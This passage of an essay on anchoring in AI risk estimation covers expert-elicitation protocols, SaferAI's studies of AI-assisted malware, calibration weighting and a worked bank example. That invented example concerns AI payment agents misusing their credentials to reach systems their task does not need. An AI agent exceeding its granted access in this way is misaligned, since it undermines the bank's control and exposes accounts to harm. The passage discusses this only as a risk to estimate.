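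3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
4. **Aggregate.** The organizers combine the second answers mathematically, for example by averaging them.

Hemming and colleagues also recommend holding back background information, including published figures, until the discussion, after everyone has made a first estimate. They say past data can clarify a question, but experts may anchor on it, even on irrelevant numbers in it, which biases the whole group's estimate.

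The guide reports that a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 showed the value of many of the protocol's steps, and that adding one discussion to a standard Delphi procedure made answers more accurate. Several of the guide's writers helped to develop the protocol. The guide cites no experiment that isolates the effect of holding back background data, the step that matters most for default scores.

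The protocol is also slow. Preparation takes two weeks to four months, and collecting answers to 20 or 30 questions takes another two to six weeks. An insurer couldn't do this for every row of its risk register, but it might do it for the two or three risks that determine whether a system launches.

### The baseline that SaferAI's experts saw

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has used IDEA to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with the help of a language model. They considered five hypothetical models, each able to solve a harder hacking exercise than the one before.

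The researchers told the experts that the group's chance of success without a language model was 25%, a figure that professional forecasters had estimated for another study. For the easiest exercise, six of the seven first answers were between 25% and 35%. The seventh was 75%, and that expert changed it to 30% after the discussion. One expert wrote 25.5%, and for the next exercise another wrote 25.1%. People who answer to a tenth of a percentage point on a question this uncertain are probably starting from 25% and adding a little.

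That may have been right. The researchers wanted to know how much a language model adds, and a model that can solve only easy exercises may add almost nothing. But if the true chance without a model was 40%, every expert who started from 25% would have given too low an estimate, and their agreement would have looked like evidence that the estimates were correct. Since no group worked without the baseline, Murray and colleagues' data can't show how much it shifted the estimates.

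The baseline didn't determine the answers to the harder questions. For the fourth exercise, the final estimates were 55% to 60% in one discussion group and 33% in the other. The first group had settled on the view that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot, while the second thought that neat exercises reveal little about messy real attacks.

Discussion can itself pull experts toward their colleagues' answers. One expert in the first group started at 40%, saw colleagues' answers of 55% and 60%, and moved to 55%. That is a weight of (55 − 40)/(57.5 − 40), or about 0.86, on the colleagues' average. The expert may have heard a very good argument, but the other group heard different arguments and stayed at about half that figure.

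*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger study, had nine cybersecurity experts estimate ten quantities in a ransomware attack on a small business, such as the number of attackers and the chance of getting in. The experts estimated each quantity at five levels of AI capability, gave a range and a reason for each of the 50 estimates, and then did a second round. They too had baseline values for attacks without AI, drawn mainly from past data. One expert gave an answer only a third as high as the baseline, which Murray and colleagues took as a sign that experts may not use all the information they receive. The answer also shows that not everyone stays close to a baseline they are given.

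SaferAI's method follows *A Practical Guide* but departs from its advice to withhold the base rates until after the first round. The researchers shared them earlier because experts can't easily say how much AI adds to a risk without knowing the base rate. They could have asked some of the experts to privately estimate the risk without AI before seeing the base rates, but that would have added ten estimates per person to a task that already takes weeks or months.

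SaferAI also ran the survey with a language model playing five cybersecurity specialists. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The model and the experts received the same baselines, so the close match on probabilities supports either set of answers less than it appears to. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which also uses language models as panelists, cites an earlier study in which simulated ratings correlated only moderately with people's and were too high on average.

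### Publishing a range, a date and the evidence

A publisher could also make the default itself more informative. In place of "2%", the insurer's register might say: "2% a year, 90% range 0.1% to 5.9%; one leak in 50 system-years; chatbots without account access; data to March 2025." (The range follows from the Beta(1, 49) distribution used for the 2% default, and the date is invented.)

The range is probably the least useful part of that label. If the same 2% carried the weight of only 2 system-years, its 90% range would run from almost zero to about 12%. That range is wider, but a reader could hardly tell from it how differently the insurer's three leaks should change the two defaults. The number of system-years directly gives the weight the default deserves, and the date and type of chatbot help the assessor judge whether the evidence still applies.

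SaferAI published its baselines in roughly this form, with a best guess, a range, a written rationale and often a warning that the sources were weak. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a small test of whether a reviewer would notice bad baselines. The researchers changed three of twelve probabilities, rewrote the rationales to match, and sent them to a cybersecurity expert, who knew only that some values might be false.

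The reviewer objected to all three. For one step of an attack, running malicious code on the victim's machines, the original estimate was 50% and the false one was 85%. The reviewer called the false values "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. If the reviewer would otherwise have said 50%, the weight on the false number was (60 − 50)/(85 − 50), or about 0.29. For another step, which the researchers had raised from 70% to 90%, the reviewer said only that the estimates felt "a little high, too".

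*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* concludes that the review process works as planned, at least for cybersecurity. The evidence for that is weak because it comes from a single reviewer who had been told to expect false values. The reviewer was also more clearly right about direction than about size, much like an auditor following the instruction to focus on direction.

The false rationales show the limits of publishing evidence. The true and false versions of the malicious-code estimate both cited the statistic that 6% of a security company's alerts concerned suspicious scripts. This was one consideration behind the original estimate of 50%, but the false version used it as proof that such scripts are hard to detect, to support an estimate of 85%. A publisher can attach real evidence to almost any number, and a reader who checks only that the statistic is genuine won't notice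 the misuse. Counts of incidents and system-years are harder to misuse in this way, though publishers often don't have them.

No experiment here compares assessors who see a bare default with others who see its evidence.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

IDEA usually gives every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's Classical Model, from 1991, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organizers know and the experts don't. Calleo (2026) describes the procedure in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*.

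For each test question, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. Over 20 questions, the truth should land about once in the lowest bin, nine times in each of the middle two and once in the highest. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose stated chances were correct would do at least this badly by luck:

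*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s* × ln(*s*/*p*)

Here *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true answers in a bin, and *p* is the expected share. The organizers compare *T* with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to get the probability.

Suppose the true answers fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 times in one expert's four bins. Then *T* is about 1.8, and the calibration score is 0.62. A second expert gives ranges that are much too narrow, so the true answers fall 5 times in each bin. *T* is then about 20.4, and the score is 0.00014.

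The organizers weight each expert's answers by multiplying this calibration score by an information score, which is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. Even if the overconfident expert's information score were twice as high, the better-calibrated expert's answers would count more than 2,000 times as much. The organizers can also set a minimum calibration score and exclude the answers of experts who fall below it. In practice, one or two people on a panel of ten can end up with nearly all the weight.

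Some evidence supports the principle. Hemming and colleagues report that past performance on similar questions identified the most valuable experts in the forecasting tournament. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of language models. The weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness and helped identify unreliable models, though other methods did better on some measures.

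Critics have objected that the weights depend on the choice of test questions, and that the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule, so experts may not do best by reporting what they really believe. Calleo adds that the calculation assumes the test questions are independent. If a bank tested its experts on the number of AI incidents at 20 companies last year, and one widely used model had performed unexpectedly badly, all 20 numbers would be higher than anyone expected. A good expert could then fail the test because of that one model.

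In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them when the questions were related. In three real social science studies, 18 to 21 test questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Calleo proposes corrected scores that remove most of the excess rejections in simulations, but an individual expert's result still depends on assumptions about how the questions are related.

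For AI risks, the harder problem is finding suitable test questions. A bank can test people on past fraud losses, but questions about catastrophes that haven't happened have no known answers, and skill at estimating fraud losses may not carry over to estimating catastrophes.

The method also doesn't reduce the influence of a default that every expert has seen. If five experts all start from the same 2%, changing their weights makes little difference to the combined estimate. A bank could try to identify people who copy defaults by planting false ones among the test questions, as SaferAI did with its reviewer. But the laboratory research found that staying close to an anchor on one question is a poor predictor of doing so on the next, so the bank might not learn much about a person from the result.

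### Sixty-four observable factors

Another approach is to ask about factors an organization can check instead of asking for likelihood directly. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, break likelihood and impact into 64 such factors. To rate the likelihood of a bias incident, for example, assessors record whether the team has tested for bias, whether the use is new, how varied the affected population is, and how often such incidents have happened before. Murphy and Matthews argue that an early impression of "low risk" is harder to keep when assessors must give specific evidence on each point.

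They have not tested this, and they say the framework still needs trials in real organizations. The idea is plausible because splitting a judgment into parts, together with note-taking, helped the audit partners and managers in the experiment by Backof and colleagues. It is also much easier for a reviewer to check whether a team tested for bias than whether "3 out of 5" was right.

Anchoring may return when assessors turn the factors into a score. Murphy and Matthews suggest a rule of thumb in which the rating starts at 1 ("Very Low") and goes up one level for each factor that applies. For the exposure of sensitive data, they count three impact factors (many users, very sensitive data and very valuable data), so the impact rating is at least 4.

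This rule contains two defaults. One is the starting value, which stands if the assessor finds no relevant factor. This is most likely with new risks, because some likelihood factors, such as the frequency of past security incidents, depend on a history that a new system doesn't have. The other is that every factor has equal weight. An agent's access to a payment system might raise the danger a hundredfold and thin documentation might raise it by a tenth, but each would add one level. Murphy and Matthews let assessors depart from the calculated rating, so it becomes a number to adjust, like a published default.

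Their suggested formula for the overall score has a more serious flaw:

risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness/5)

All three inputs run from 1 to 5. Rating the controls 5 makes the last term zero, so one optimistic rating can reduce the risk score to zero even when likelihood and impact are both at their maximum.

An organization could still use a scoring system's factors by having assessors record them first and then estimate a probability themselves, without seeing a calculated rating. Collecting the evidence takes time, but the organization can spread the work across its security, data and legal teams.

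### A bank's estimate from start to finish

All the numbers in this example are invented. A bank uses AI agents to match incoming payments with invoices, and each agent has a login to several internal systems. The bank wants to know how likely an agent is to misuse its credentials at least once in the next twelve months, where misuse means accessing an account or system that its task doesn't require. Last year the bank ran 40 of these agents in a pilot, and four misused their credentials.

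A vendor's register gives a default of 2% a year. According to its notes, the figure is worth 10 system-years of evidence about agents like these. The justified weight on the default is therefore 10/(10 + 40), or 0.2, and the justified estimate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%.

Five assessors read the pilot's results and privately write down a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess. They see the default and its notes only after they have done this. Anyone who changes an estimate must write down why.

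| Assessor | Private range | Private best guess | After seeing the default | Weight on the default | Reason for the move | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% to 12% | 6% | 4% | 0.50 | "The vendor has seen more agents than we have" | 5% |
| B | 3% to 15% | 8% | 8% | 0 | None (no change) | 7% |
| C | 4% to 20% | 10% | 8% | 0.25 | "Some of the vendor's agents have the same access controls" | 8% |
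| D | 5% to 25% | 12% | 2% | 1.00 | "I'd rather not have to explain a different number" | 9% |
| E | 5% to 30% | 14% | 11% | 0.25 | "Our pilot was small" | 11% |
| Average | | 10% | 6.6% | 0.425 | | 8% |

The group's private estimates average 10%. After the assessors see the 2% default, the average falls to 6.6%, so the group has given the default a weight of (10 − 6.6)/(10 − 2), or 0.425, which is more than twice the justified 0.2.

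The written reasons show where the excess came from. A's reason is false, because the vendor's figure counts as 10 system-years of evidence and the bank has 40 of its own. D gives no evidence, and D's new answer is below the 5% that D had privately called the lowest plausible value. The facilitator asks both to reconsider. The facilitator also asks B why the default should get no weight, because questioning only the people who moved towards it would push the result up.

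After the review, the average is 8%, and the weight on the default is (10 − 8)/(10 − 2), or 0.25. The excess pull has fallen from 0.225 to 0.05.

Suppose a misuse costs the bank $500,000 on average, and requiring a person to approve any access to a new system would prevent nearly all misuse for $25,000 per agent each year. At the default of 2%, the expected loss is $10,000 per agent, so the approval step appears to cost more than it saves, but at 8% the expected loss is $40,000 and the step is worth paying for.

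The procedure recorded how the bank's estimate moved, but it did not establish the true risk. All five assessors relied on the same pilot, and if the agents share one model, 40 system-years may provide much less evidence than they seem to. The bank's vendor was also unusually helpful in supplying notes on the evidence behind the default. Without them, the facilitator couldn't have calculated the 0.2 or shown that A was wrong.

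### When to show the default first

For a well-understood risk, this procedure could make the bank's estimate worse. Suppose the bank also uses scanning software that has hardly changed in ten years. The published default for a serious misreading is a 1% chance per year, based on 2,000 system-years (again, the numbers are invented). The bank has run 40 copies for a year and seen one misreading, a rate of 2.5%. Combining the two sources gives 21/2,040, or about 1.03%, so the default should get nearly all the weight.

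If the assessors first settle on 2.5% and are so attached to it that they give the default a weight of only 0.3, they will report 2.05%, twice the justified figure. If they see the default first and give it a weight of 0.85, they will report about 1.2%. Giving the default too much weight does harm with a new agent but little with the scanner, because the scanner's default is good. The auditors with blank forms made a similar mistake when they changed ratings needlessly.

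Showing the default first therefore makes sense when its publisher reports plenty of recent evidence from similar systems used in similar ways, and the organization has little evidence of its own. Assessors should estimate first when the model, its access or its safeguards have changed since the default's date, or when the publisher doesn't explain where the number came from. They should also estimate first whenever the purpose is to check the default, even if the default seems good.

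Whoever sorts the risks into these groups can be wrong about which ones are stable. To guard against this, a bank could pick a few supposedly stable risks at random each year and have assessors privately estimate a range for each before seeing the default. If these ranges are consistently above or consistently below the published numbers, the risks may have changed without anyone noticing.
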